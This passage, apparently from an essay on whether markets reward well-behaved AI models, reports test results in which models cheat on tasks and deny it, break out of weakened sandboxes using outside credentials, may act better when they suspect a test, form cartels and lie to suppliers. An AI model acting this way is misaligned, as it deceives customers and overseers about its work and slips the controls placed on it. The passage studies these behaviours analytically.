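| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test has 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between Astra and Fable, but not the gap between either of them and Grok.

Companies rarely publish revenue for individual models, so only crude figures are available to show whether the models that cheat less also sell better. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. By that estimate, the two companies with the lowest cheating rates were already the two largest suppliers to businesses a year before Gray Swan published its results.

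We would expect this if customers reward good conduct, but it could easily have other explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI may sell more because their models are more capable, and capable models may have less need to cheat. Sales may also lead to good conduct, since a company with more revenue can spend more on testing and training. Google's three models have very different cheating rates, so we can't infer from its total sales which kind of conduct its customers prefer. Someone might choose a Flash model, from Google's cheaper and faster line, without knowing or caring that it cheats. Customers couldn't have used Gray Swan's figures before December, although some may have caught agents cheating at work.

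An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A platform that sells access to many models could show the cheating rates to a random half of its business customers, then compare which models the two groups chose over the following months. If the rates made no difference to those choices, publishing them would do little to help well-behaved models win customers.

Conduct in one test may also be a poor guide to conduct in another. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in mid-2026, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks, and all but one cheated under ordinary instructions. Stricter instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant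 failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. In four models, though, a prompt against cheating made it more common.

So instructions limited cheating much more than they improved bargaining in Anthropic's markets. A business that knows about the cheating can reduce it by writing better prompts.

A customer may not know that a model is cheating, because successful cheating looks like skill. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of tasks on average under ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. Suppose one model honestly solves 30% of tasks, while another honestly solves 10% but appears to solve 50%. A customer who looks only at the pass rate will choose the second model and rely on work that is mostly fake.

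### Developers who select for conduct

Developers see far more of their models' behaviour than customers do, and they can change it before release. Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and measured how often models used files or credentials from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 Arrives with Stronger Bug Hunting and Less Sandbox-Breaking Behavior* (2026). No market could have produced such a large drop between two releases. The drop fits the breeder scenario, in which people decide which traits the next generation will have.

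Mythos 5.2 also voices suspicion that it is in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If it behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and exactly like Mythos 5 otherwise, it would score 3.1% if it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios. That rate is plausible, because in different tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, although considering a possibility is weaker than believing it.

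Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same sandbox test, nearly as low as Mythos 5.2, but voiced such suspicions less often. This suggests that a model can score this low without voicing them unusually often, so at least part of the improvement in Mythos 5.2 is probably real.

A newer model may improve in one kind of conduct but not in another. In Andon Labs' arena, Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in every game. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it still lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, although the larger GPT-6 Astra never did. A customer who trusts one model because of another's record therefore takes a risk, even if both come from the same company.

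Developers also have stronger reasons to correct some faults than others. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox can harm its developer as well as outsiders, and may bring the developer bad publicity. An agent that flatters its users or steers them to a partner's products may increase the developer's income. Independent tests matter more for faults that may benefit the developer, and Gray Swan has begun to publish some. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's test for sycophancy and 30.7% on its test for *dark patterns*, which are ways of manipulating users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

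### Agents that pay their own running costs

Selection by wealth would act on AI agents most directly if they had to earn enough to keep running, but well-documented cases are hard to find. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, each run by one or more agents that chose the stock, prices and suppliers. According to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents could ask Andon Labs staff to restock the machines for a fee, so they had some expenses. The report doesn't show that sales covered the cost of running the models, or that an agent would stop running if they didn't.

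The simulated vending machines allow a rough comparison of income with model fees. A year of Vending-Bench costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the simulated income were real, it would easily cover the fees for both models. After subtracting the fees and the initial $500, about $14,200 would remain with Astra and $13,800 with Sol. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

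Whether Astra or Sol spread faster would depend on what limited their growth. If suitable sites for vending machines were scarce, an owner would want the model that earned the most per site, which is Astra by a narrow margin. If money for computing were scarce, the owner would want the model that earned the most per dollar of model fees. Astra gains about $19 per dollar and Sol about $134, so the owner would run Sol, the model that lies to suppliers. The owner could make either choice without considering whether the agent was honest.
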